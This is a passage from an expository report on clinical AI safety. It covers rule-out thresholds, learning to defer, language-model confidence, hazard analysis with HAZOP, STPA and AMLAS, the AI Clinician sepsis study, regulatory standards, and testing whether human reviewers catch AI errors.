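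Kim and colleagues applied the method to two commercial AIs that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for reading mammograms. They used 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 with cancer confirmed by biopsy and 600 that long-term follow-up showed to be benign. The first AI had the better AUC, 0.928 against 0.882. But when the researchers allowed no missed cancers in the rule-out zone, the first AI could rule out only 167 cases and the second could rule out 290, so choosing the product with the higher AUC would have meant more work for radiologists. The first AI was more efficient at reliability levels below about 95%.

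The method also showed that the radiologists who originally read these mammograms were least accurate in the AI's rule-out zone, because they flagged many healthy women as suspicious. This is some evidence for letting the AI clear such cases alone, since a second look by a human might mostly add false alarms.

However, the figures of 167 and 290 are fragile. With no misses allowed, the rule-out zone has to end at the lowest-scoring cancer in the data, so a single unusual mammogram determines each product's result. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds this strict depend on sparse data and may be unstable. "100%" here means that the AI missed none of these 400 cancers, and a new set of patients could easily include a cancer with a lower score.

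### Why a cut-off stops working in another population

The mammogram data are also limited because 40% of the women had cancer, whereas routine screening typically finds it in fewer than 1 woman in 100. Predictive values change with prevalence even if the AI and the cut-off stay the same.

In the screening example, the cut-off cleared 6% of people with cancer and about 61% of people without it. Suppose those two shares stay fixed while the programme moves to other populations of 10,000:

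| Prevalence | People with cancer | Cancers missed | People cleared | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 3 | 6,027 | 99.95% |
| 1% | 100 | 6 | 6,000 | 99.90% |
| 2% | 200 | 12 | 5,945 | 99.80% |
| 5% | 500 | 30 | 5,782 | 99.48% |

At 5% prevalence, perhaps in a clinic for people with a family history of the disease, the AI misses 30 cancers, but the requirement allows only 5. The software is the same, and its sensitivity is still 94%. The clinic would have to lower the cut-off so that the AI clears fewer people, and pay for more human review.

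Ruling in, by contrast, becomes less reliable as the disease gets rarer. Suppose an AI is tested on 1,000 women, 400 of them with cancer. It rules in 200 women, 190 of whom have cancer, so its PPV is 95%. In 10,000 women with 1% prevalence, the same cut-off would find about 48 cancers and raise 165 false alarms, for a PPV of 22%. A hospital that used this cut-off at 1% prevalence would send mostly healthy women for biopsies.

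The test set also has to be large enough. If a test clears 6,000 people and 6 of them turn out to have cancer, the measured NPV is 99.9%, but the true miss rate could plausibly be almost twice as high. To be 95% confident that the NPV is at least 99.9%, the programme could accept at most one missed cancer in those 6,000, or none in about 3,000. A set of 1,000 mammograms is too small to support a claim of 99.9%, even if the test misses no cancers.

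### Learning to defer

The three zones do not depend on who receives the gray cases. If radiologists are no better than the AI at a certain kind of case, handing it over adds little but delay. "Learning to defer" tries to fix this by training a second component, the rejector, on past cases with the AI's answer, a human's answer and the correct answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) says the ideal rule is to hand over a case when the human is at least as likely as the AI to be right.

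This rule reduces the total number of errors but doesn't guarantee any level of reliability. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right about a difficult scan and the radiologist has 55%, the AI keeps the scan despite a 40% chance of being wrong. In its basic form, the rule treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. A clinic that needs a minimum standard should probably set the safe zones first and limit learning to defer to deciding how humans handle the remaining cases.

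Most tests of learning to defer use simulated humans. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made both with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists alone 91.9%. Standard learning to defer did no better than the AI alone, at 92.0%. Adding a third option, a human who sees the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%. With this option, the system sent 38% of cases to humans.

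That is a large gain, but the "human" was a pooled average of several radiologists, because no single one had read every image. A hospital has to assign each case to one person. Surprisingly, the rejector did just as well when it received only the name of the finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, and no image. Such a system is close to a lookup table of who should judge each finding. A hospital could write that table into its operating boundary, where clinicians can read it and object to it.

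The rejector learns how good particular humans were at a particular time. Mou and colleagues cite a study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms had a specificity of 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. A rejector trained on the early readings would send radiologists too many cases later in the morning. Mou and colleagues built a version that tracks time and the human's recent results, and tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired during the day. The average AUC of the combined system rose from 0.792 to 0.836. They had exaggerated the tiredness to make the methods easier to compare, so the real benefit may be smaller. The system also gets the human's results only on cases it hands over, so if it stops handing cases to a tired radiologist, it can't detect when the radiologist has recovered.

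Hand-overs cause some of the staff's fatigue. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated humans whose accuracy first improves and then falls as they work through cases, and trained a system to save their effort for the cases where it helps most. Late in a session, the AI may keep a hard case that it would have handed over earlier. This can raise average accuracy, but it also gives the AI more authority when staff are exhausted, without anybody deciding that it should have it. In a bounded design, the operating boundary would have to limit how far the AI's share can grow.

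### When the AI is a language model

A language model answers in text, usually without a score that a clinic can set a threshold on. The obvious substitute is to ask the model how confident it is. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Answer or Defer?* with eight models that can read images. Each model looked at single slices from brain MRI scans, judged whether there was a tumour or other gross abnormality, and gave its confidence from 0 to 100.

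For patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no confidence threshold selected even a small set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less, even when the researchers picked the threshold after seeing which answers were right. At a 10% error rate, the best model could keep its answers for 24% of the scan slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. One medical model, MedGemma-4B, gave an average confidence of 95% while missing more than half of the lesions. The models were fairly small and were tested on slices, whereas a radiologist would see the whole scan, so the best current systems may do better. But a clinic would need to show that with its own cases before using a model's stated confidence to decide when to hand a case to a human.

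Another substitute is to ask the same question several times and trust the answer if it doesn't change. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) sampled eight answers to each medical exam question. When all eight agreed at the first attempt, they were still wrong 13.4% of the time, because a model can repeat the same misconception eight times. The researchers then checked whether the eight explanations supported each other and whether the answer survived when the model saw evidence against it. With a threshold set on separate questions to keep errors below 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9% of those wrong. This is useful progress, but still far from the one error in a thousand that the screening example requires.

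Models may also fail on the same cases, which limits the value of asking a second model. Benchmarks rarely test whether a model can recognise that it should stop, as *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) points out. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an oncology test that does. It has 2,005 decision points, 1,586 from US cancer guidelines and 419 from published case reports on colorectal cancer. Some require a treatment choice, and others require the model to ask for missing information or move the patient to a different part of the guideline.

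The test covered nine leading models released between June 2025 and April 2026. The best model solved 34% of the items, and 42.1% of the items were solved by none of the nine. The models had the most trouble working out which part of a guideline applied. Of the items that required moving to another section of the same guideline, 77% were solved by no model, compared with 22% of those that required choosing between options at one point in it.

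The 42% probably overstates how often the models would give bad advice. On the case reports, the "correct" answer was whatever the patient's doctors had done, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. On the guideline items alone, the figure was 36%. The scoring was also strict, although two oncologists who checked 80 of the unsolved items agreed that the official answer was wrong in only two. The models also had no tools during the test, and newer models may do better.

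The results on caution matter more for setting thresholds. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview committed to a treatment too early on about 21% of the guideline items, compared with 4–8% for the other seven models, and were no more accurate overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview requested more evidence 4 times, compared with 155 times for its predecessor. If a clinic relies on the model to request help, an upgrade could remove most hand-overs to a human.

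Zhang, Li and colleagues propose a separate "boundary classifier" that would run alongside the main model and predict whether each case is within the model's abilities. If it is, the case would go to whichever model is best at that type of question. Otherwise, it would go to a clinician along with the model's reasoning. The researchers haven't built or tested the classifier.

The idea is sensible because the system no longer relies on the model to assess its own answers, but the classifier needs its own threshold. Suppose the model is wrong on 300 of 1,000 cases, and the classifier catches 90% of these while passing 80% of the correct ones. It passes 560 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, so about 1 in 20 of the answers it passes is still wrong, and it sends the other 410 cases to clinicians. The classifier could also share the model's weakness. To route a patient correctly, it has to detect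 that the usual pathway doesn't apply, and all nine models did worst at this.

### Bad scores, unfamiliar cases and full queues

A risk score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of disease, so that about 10% of patients with a score of 10% have the disease. Miscalibration does the most harm when a clinic takes the score at face value, for example by clearing everyone with a stated risk below 0.1%. The Safety-Aware ROC method is less affected because it uses the score only to rank patients and measures reliability from confirmed diagnoses. For the same reason, recalibrating the score won't fix an AI that ranks patients badly.

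The score can be wrong for one group even when the overall figure is good. In the screening example, suppose 600 of the 6,000 cleared people have a rare condition that makes tumours hard to see, and five of the six missed cancers are among them. Their miss rate is 1 in 120, eight times the limit, though the programme as a whole still meets its requirement. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that such uneven calibration can make an AI's choice of when to abstain harmful for patients with under-represented conditions. In learning to defer, the estimate of the human's skill can also be wrong, in which case the system sends cases to the worse judge.

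Unfamiliar cases are harder to handle because every method here learns its thresholds from past cases. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues show why it matters who a model is tested on. On scans of healthy volunteers, one model met the 5% error limit without handing over anything, because it rarely reported a tumour. In glioma patients, it missed 58% of the slices with lesions. The statistical guarantee from Wang and colleagues also holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A stricter threshold may not help, because an AI can give a very confident score to an image unlike any it has seen. It is safer to check the input before the AI scores it, and to hand over scans from a type of machine or an age group that was absent from the test data.

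Even a well-chosen threshold fails if clinicians don't have time to review all the cases handed to them. Suppose the screening programme sees 100 people a day and hands over 40, and its clinicians can review 45. If a new group of patients raises the hand-overs to 55, the backlog grows by ten cases a day. After 20 working days, 200 people are waiting, some of whom have cancer, and reviewing their cases would take more than four days.

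A hospital shouldn't respond to a bad week by moving the cut-offs so that the AI keeps more cases, although some methods build this in. The fatigue-aware system caps the human workload, so the AI has to decide whatever exceeds the cap. The Safety-Aware ROC method lets a hospital fix the workload and one reliability level, then calculates the other level it can still achieve, which is useful for planning.

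It is better to keep the reliability levels fixed and decide in advance what happens when the queue fills up. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) recommends linking an AI's autonomy to a measurable signal, an action agreed beforehand and a named person responsible for escalation. A screening clinic could use its backlog as the signal and postpone new appointments when the backlog exceeds two days' work. An emergency department can't postpone its patients, so it would need extra clinicians on call before it could rely on hand-overs.

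## Finding the hazards and building the safety argument

Hazard analysis is the usual way to find out which AI errors would hurt a patient and what could go wrong in the clinic even when the AI is right. A reliability threshold doesn't identify these hazards, because it only limits how often the AI may be wrong. Most of the claims in a safety case come from the results of the hazard analysis.

### A hazard analysis from start to finish

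The team begins by mapping the pathway for the invented service, which renews the blood-pressure tablet lisinopril for adults on a steady dose. The patient asks for a renewal, the software fetches the pharmacy history and test results, the AI questions the patient and decides whether to renew, and the pharmacy dispenses the tablets. A duty physician takes any hand-over.

The map needs enough detail to show what people check. Sujan, White and colleagues estimated in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022) that intensive care staff check about 70 pieces of information by hand before starting one insulin infusion. They interviewed 26 people, including patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators, about replacing the current pump with either one that sets itself up from barcodes or an autonomous one that adjusts the insulin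 within pre-set limits. A map with a single box for "nurse sets up pump" would not show which of the 70 checks the new pump leaves out.

Next, the team asks how each step can fail. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, the team applies a list of guide words such as "no" and "late" to every step. Here is the result for one step, in which the software fetches the patient's latest potassium result:

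| Guide word | What could happen | Safety requirement | Who or what meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No result arrives, and the software treats the gap as normal | Never approve without a result | Fixed code outside the AI |
| More | Two results arrive, and the software uses the older one | Use the newest, and hand over if they conflict | Fixed code outside the AI |
| Other than | The result belongs to another patient | Show name, date of birth and test date beside the value | The physician's screen |
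| Late | A high result arrives after the approval | Read late results daily and call the patient | The duty physician |
| Part of | Results arrive from only some of the local laboratories | Connect the others or exclude their patients | The clinic's management |

The team then rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. Lisinopril can raise potassium, and a very high level can stop the heart. Suppose the service handles 10,000 requests a year, 50 of them from patients with dangerously high potassium, and 4% of potassium results fail to arrive. If the software treats a missing result as normal, about two of those 50 patients will get their tablets. The 4% is a guess until the service has run for a while, so the team should record a range. At 20%, ten patients a year would be in danger, though two are enough to justify a control.

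A requirement assigned to a person, such as "the physician checks the result", is usually the weakest control, because busy people skip checks and are prone to automation bias. Such requirements are easy to write, so it is tempting to assign every requirement this way. Controls in code have side effects. Blocking every request with a missing result adds about 400 hand-overs a year, and some patients may run out of tablets while they wait. The team therefore has to analyse the hand-over step again with the extra work included.

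Some failures affect only certain patients. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) planned a safety case for an AI that listens to emergency calls in Wales and alerts the call handler to a possible cardiac arrest. Few of these calls are in Welsh, so the AI may have too little Welsh speech to learn from. An average over all calls would hide any resulting errors, so the team wanted the developer to supply evidence specifically about Welsh-language calls.

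### Unsafe actions between people and machines

HAZOP covers one step at a time and can miss harm that occurs when every step works as designed, as with the high potassium result in a hospital record that Doctronic's AI couldn't open. Analysts can look for this kind of hazard with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. They model people and machines as controllers that act on each other and respond to feedback, then identify when an action, or the lack of one, would be unsafe.

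Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to clinicians who diagnose patients with help from an AI:

1. They named the losses they wanted to prevent, such as harm to the patient, and five hazards that could cause them. One was a clinician relying too heavily on the AI, and another was a clinician dismissing it.
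2. They drew the control structure, with five control actions. For example, the AI provides a diagnosis and the clinician verifies it.
3. For each action, they asked what would happen if the controller omitted it, did it wrongly, did it at the wrong time, or continued for too long or not long enough. This gave 12 unsafe control actions.
4. They worked back to the causes and found 22 loss scenarios. In one, the AI's explanation is technically correct but doesn't fit the way the clinician thinks about the case, so the clinician misreads it.

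They derived six design guidelines from these results and built a prototype screen. The screen shows how closely different methods of explaining the AI's diagnosis agree, on the theory that disagreement should make the clinician look again. They tested the idea on 40 images of moles and melanomas. Two methods that highlight the important parts of an image had an average overlap of only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

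Hagiwara and colleagues count 0.4 or less as low agreement, so nearly every image would set off the warning, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. In their example of a suspicious mole, the "low" score that prompts a second look is 0.363, well above the average. They haven't yet tested the screen with clinicians, so the hazards they found are more useful for now than the remedy.

In the lisinopril service, one control action is the duty physician stopping a renewal. The physician may fail to stop an unsafe renewal if they wrongly believe the AI has read the hospital record, so the screen should list the records the AI could not open. A HAZOP of the data steps would probably find the missing record, but it could easily miss the physician's false belief.

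Hagiwara and colleagues rate STPA above HAZOP for modelling how people and AI interact. This seems right, although they didn't run both methods on the same system, and they left data quality and algorithm failures out of their analysis. Assessing the safety of an AI physician requires both kinds of analysis, and a sensible split is to use HAZOP for the data steps and STPA for reviews, overrides and hand-overs.

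### The AI Clinician study

The AI Clinician, a sepsis prototype from Imperial College London, is a good example of turning hazards into tests. Its developers published the system in 2018 and the safety study in July 2022, using patient records from 2001 to 2012.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the AI learned to dose fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. The developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 patient states. The AI learned to choose among 25 dose combinations through reinforcement learning, with a reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and a penalty if the patient had died.

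Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, asked what this AI could do to hurt someone. Since it controls two drugs, and a patient can get too much or too little of each, they worked with clinicians to define four hazardous scenarios. They then counted how often the human clinicians in the records had made each decision:

| Hazardous decision | Patient's condition | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians made the decision |
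|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | High blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid dose | Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The researchers checked what the AI would have recommended at the same moments. Doctors don't agree on exactly where low or high blood pressure begins, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a range of cut-offs. The AI made significantly fewer hazardous decisions in three scenarios, but the difference was not significant in the third row of the table, which had few cases. The statistical test treated every decision as independent, although each patient contributed many, so the results are probably less certain than they appear.

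The original AI learned only from whether patients survived, so dangerous doses carried no separate penalty. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each recorded decision that matched one of the four scenarios. They chose the penalty's size by trial and error.

Human clinicians made at least one of the four hazardous decisions at 21,489 (2.2%) of the 984,269 points in the data. The original AI chose them 20,079 times and the retrained AI 18,929 times, which is 12% less often than the clinicians. The retrained AI also recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, perhaps to treat low blood pressure that the clinicians had left untreated.

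This improvement is real but small. The retrained AI still recommended almost 19,000 decisions that its developers had defined as unsafe, because a penalty makes such decisions less likely but doesn't rule them out. Software can detect all four scenarios from the data, so a fixed check could have blocked all of these recommendations and called a doctor. An AI with authority to treat patients would need such a check.

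The researchers also used records of patients treated by human doctors to estimate how well patients would do under each policy. The median score was 99.5 for the original AI, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. These are points on the AI's reward scale, not survival rates. Festor and colleagues conclude that the AI became safer with little loss of performance. They may be right, but the retrained AI's score includes the new penalties, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the fall from 99.5 to 90 reflects worse care.

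The comparison with clinicians is also weaker than it looks. Doctors appeared to neglect more than half of the episodes of very low blood pressure, but they did so more often in patients who were less ill, and may have chosen to wait. Other patients were dying, and *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) explains that doctors often stop vasopressors when a patient moves to comfort care, and that the records don't label these decisions. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude such patients but expected that some remained. Those patients make the clinicians look more dangerous and may also teach the AI to withhold treatment from people who could recover.

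Later work has mostly stayed away from actual treatment. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 doctors in a simulated ward with recommendations invented by the researchers, and the doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe ones. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the real system at two NHS trusts without showing its output to the doctors on duty. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a follow-on study that would use the system at the bedside in four intensive care units. The registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, gives June 2023 as the completion date, but it was last updated in February 2023 and its status is "unknown".

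*Beyond Prediction* (2025) reports a test of whether this system, used in intensive care, could also be used in emergency departments. Fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour, so the AI would have had to estimate the missing data for almost everyone. Any operating boundary for the system should include this limit.

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) presents a sepsis agent built on a language model. On 725 recorded episodes, it had the lowest rate of unsafe actions of all the methods compared, and older reinforcement-learning systems gave more extreme overdoses. But this test used past records, as did the tests of the sepsis models listed in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026). *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues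 that the evidence should get stronger as an AI's actions become more immediate and harder to reverse, and vasopressor doses are among the most immediate treatments.

### How AMLAS connects hazards to the model

The sepsis researchers used the principles of AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning that comes from the University of York. It starts from a finished hazard analysis of the whole system. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, then set out six stages:

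1. Scoping: decide which safety requirements the AI component must meet, given what people and other software will catch.
2. Requirements: turn these into measurable targets, such as a maximum rate of missed cancers on each type of X-ray machine.
3. Data: specify and check the data needed to meet the targets. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for acute kidney failure whose training data were 93.6% male.
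4. Learning: train the model, test it during development and record the reasons for the main choices.
5. Verification: test the finished model against each requirement, using data kept apart from development.
6. Deployment: test the model inside the real system and monitor the assumptions behind it.

Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and the team returns to an earlier stage if the results are bad. If the model misses cancers on one type of scanner, for example, the team may need to collect more images from that scanner or exclude it from the model's scope of use.

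Companies can easily set targets without linking them to hazards. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, took two makers of healthcare AI through the six stages. Both understood the idea of a whole-system assessment but judged safety mostly by performance figures. One of them, whose AI predicts which patients will need unplanned care, wanted an AUC above 0.80, which doesn't show which patients the AI misses. Its other target, no missed cases among extreme events such as deaths, is much closer to a safety requirement. Two companies are too few to generalise from.

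AMLAS covers only the AI component. The York programme later published a companion method, SACE, for the safety case of a whole autonomous system (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*). AMLAS also focuses on models trained on labelled examples before use. A clinic that rents a large language model can't inspect its training data or process, so the clinic has little evidence for AMLAS stages 3 and 4 and must rely more on testing and on limits imposed outside the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vendor may also change the model without notice. The safety argument should therefore name the exact version it covers.

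### A short safety argument for one task

Lee and colleagues use a common notation with three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the software never approves a renewal without a potassium result". Evidence is a fact that bears on the claim, such as a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. AMLAS uses Goal Structuring Notation, which presents much the same parts in a diagram. Claims become "goals", the reasoning becomes "strategies", and separate boxes hold the context and assumptions.

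For the lisinopril service, the top claim might be that renewing lisinopril through the service is "acceptably safe" for adults who have taken the same dose for at least six months. The team has to define "acceptably safe". Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing the definition on an existing system, published standards or the views of experts and users. Here it could mean that serious harm is no more common than when the clinic's physicians renew the drug themselves.

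The argument is that the service can harm a patient in three ways: the AI approves the wrong request inside its boundary, something fails when a case leaves the boundary, or the patient's condition changes after the approval. The team therefore has to support three smaller claims. All the evidence below is invented:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inside the boundary, with every required fact present, fewer than 1 in 1,000 approvals are wrong | Physicians with full records re-examined 3,000 approvals and found no errors | Few of the patients were over 80 |
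| 2. When a case leaves the boundary, the software issues nothing and a human deals with the patient before the tablets run out | 200 test cases covering every exclusion, and a drill in which the duty physician didn't answer | Two patients in the drill waited all weekend |
| 3. If a patient leaves the boundary during the 90 days after approval, somebody finds out in time to act | Daily pharmacy data on new prescriptions | The data don't show pregnancy or supplements bought in a shop |

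Claim 1 holds only inside the boundary. The 3,000 approvals provide no evidence about patients without a potassium result or about other drugs. As in the cancer-screening example, about 3,000 cases without an error are just enough to support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate, if future patients resemble those in the test.

Claim 2 needs a different kind of evidence, because the AI's accuracy hardly matters once it has stopped. The hand-over can fail even when the software stops correctly, as it did for the two patients who waited all weekend. The clinic could fix this by arranging weekend cover or by letting the pharmacist give a short supply without waiting for the physician.

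Claim 3 is false as written because nobody would learn of a pregnancy in time. The team could change the boundary or the claim by shortening the supply to 30 days, excluding patients who might become pregnant, or accepting the remaining risk and recording who accepted it and why.

### The standards that ask for this work

Several standards require a version of this analysis, though none of them settles how much risk is acceptable for a particular AI:

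| Standard | Who uses it | Current version | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Makers of medical devices | 2019 | Finding hazards, controlling risks and judging what remains |
| BS 30440 | Makers and assessors of healthcare AI | 2023 | Evidence about an AI product that an auditor can check |
| DCB0129 | Makers of health IT for England's health service | 4.2, from 2018 | Clinical risk management during development |
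| DCB0160 | English organisations that use health IT | 3.2, from 2018 | Clinical risk management during local set-up and use |

ISO 14971 applies to devices of all kinds, so it contains little about AI. In June 2026, ISO published a companion on machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2. It leaves the requirements of ISO 14971 unchanged and excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). The new guidance therefore does not cover an AI physician that interviews patients through a language model, even if ISO 14971 applies.

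The exclusion is also hard to apply. *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), from the testing and certification organisation NSF, points out that a language model restricted to choosing between a few answers works much like the classifiers that the guidance does cover. NSF praises the table of hazards and possible controls. But the guidance lists problems such as sample size and drift (a model's performance changing over time) without showing how to measure them.

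Under the two English standards, which predate today's language models, the maker writes a safety case for the product, and the hospital or practice assesses how its own staff will use it. The local assessment matters because a chest X-ray tool that sorts scans safely in one hospital may become a substitute for diagnosis in another. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to provide a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log that records each hazard from detection to monitoring.

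NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) included a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September. Earlier focus groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory, but found gaps on AI and thought the checks on compliance were too weak. Although the standards are described as mandatory, the law currently requires health bodies only to "have regard to" them. NHS England says that future versions will probably use newer powers that require organisations, including IT suppliers, to comply.

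### Can a safety case become paperwork?

The main objection to safety cases is that the people writing them know the conclusion before they start. A company that has already built its AI and promised a launch date will look for evidence that the AI is safe, and a long, tidy document can make weak evidence look convincing. Leveson, who developed STPA, has made this criticism for years.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which an independent adviser had approved. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed key dangers, partly because so many people assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

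Healthcare AI has some of the same pressures. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a car's emergency braking, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that following AMLAS produces for a single AI component. One company that Laher and colleagues interviewed warned that engineers may see safety as extra work that takes them away from their main job. The easiest way to finish 34 documents is to fill in a template. NSF similarly says that a risk file can cite the new ISO guidance at every clause and still fail under serious scrutiny.

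Defenders of safety cases reply that writing the argument down lets other people challenge it. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check that each case is complete and its evidence authentic. This helps only if the reviewers can do more than read the document. They should be able to run their own tests, interview the staff who take hand-overs, and refuse approval. Their fee shouldn't depend on their decision. Calling reviewers independent guarantees very little by itself, since the Nimrod's adviser was independent too.

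Requiring evidence against each claim, as in the lisinopril table, also helps. Festor and colleagues similarly listed caveats next to each of their hazardous scenarios, including the lack of an agreed definition of low blood pressure. A stricter rule would have the team state, before testing, which result would make it give up the claim. For the second lisinopril claim, that could be one patient running out of tablets during the drill.

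Some of the disagreement is about what a safety case is for. In the ambulance project, Sujan and colleagues describe its aim as making a system's risks explicit, because developers and regulators usually have to negotiate what counts as acceptably safe. This aim is more modest than proving safety and easier to defend. It also lets reviewers check the hazard log for changes the team made because of what it found, such as narrowing the boundary, adding a control or dropping a claim. If there are none, the analysis probably had little influence on the design.

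## Testing whether human oversight catches the AI's errors

When a clinic relies on human review, its safety case includes the claim that the reviewer will notice a harmful AI decision and correct it. The reviewer is the duty physician in the invented lisinopril service, and at Doctronic it is the physician who checks each renewal for the first 250 patients. A clinic can test the claim by giving reviewers some decisions it knows are wrong.

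### How to plant errors

A basic test has five steps:

1. Collect past cases for which several clinicians, with the full record in front of them, agree on the right decision.
2. Put errors into some of the AI's decisions. The hazard analysis supplies the list, such as a potassium result from another patient or a renewal of a drug that a hospital stopped last week. Grade each error by how badly it could hurt someone.
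3. Mix these cases into the ordinary queue, on the ordinary screen and at the ordinary pace. Reviewers should know that the clinic runs such tests, but not which cases are tests.
4. Record what the reviewer did with every case, whether any change was right and how long it took. Then ask reviewers about the workload, for example with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about effort and time pressure.
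5. Have other clinicians decide the same cases without seeing the AI's answer, and score the AI's original answers with no review. The clinic can then compare human alone, AI alone and both together.

If the test runs in a live queue, software has to block the planted decisions even when the reviewer approves them. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags.

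The clinic also has to choose how many errors to plant. Reviewers who find a mistake in every third case will probably stay more alert than those who find one in every fifty, so a test with too many errors will overstate the share they normally catch. But too few errors give an imprecise estimate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53–67%. At one error in every fifty cases, planting 200 errors requires 10,000 cases, so most clinics would have to spread them over months.

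Waiting for the AI's own mistakes would take even longer. If 2% of Doctronic's renewals were wrong, one renewal for each of the first 250 patients would give reviewers only about five errors to find. An agreement rate, like the one the Utah pilot collects, doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors, because a physician who approves everything unread agrees with the AI every time. Time per case is a better warning sign. If half the approvals take under ten seconds, physicians aren't reading the medication history in those cases.

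### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the 20 errors, so 8 pass. But reviewers also see 980 correct decisions, and they will change some of those for the worse:

| Arrangement | AI errors that pass | Correct decisions made wrong | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Review with no wrong overrides | 8 | 0 | 8 |
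| Review with 1% wrong overrides | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Review with 2% wrong overrides | 8 | 20 | 28 |

If reviewers wrongly change 12 of the AI's 980 correct decisions, or about 1.2%, they introduce as many errors as they correct. A study that measures only how many errors reviewers catch would not measure the errors they introduce.

The break-even point falls as the AI improves. If the AI errs in 0.2% of cases, the same reviewers catch about one error per 1,000 cases, and two wrong overrides would make review harmful on a simple count. Reviewers would also get less practice at spotting errors.

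A simple count gives all errors equal weight, which is usually wrong. Review is well worth having if the 12 caught errors include a renewal that would have caused a fatal bleed and the 20 wrong overrides each led to an unnecessary appointment. It may not be if the wrong overrides leave patients without their apixaban. The harm grades from the second step are therefore needed for overrides as well as for planted errors.

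Whether the review appears to work also depends on the comparison. Suppose clinicians working alone would get 50 of the 1,000 cases wrong. A hospital that compares the reviewed AI with clinicians working alone will see errors fall from 50 to 28 and call the review a success, although the AI alone would have made only 20 errors.

### Wrong advice in front of clinicians

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

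| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The exact figures won't carry over to a hospital, because the study used no real AI and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate from a product. Part of the fall in accuracy may also come from losing a helpful hint rather than from being misled.

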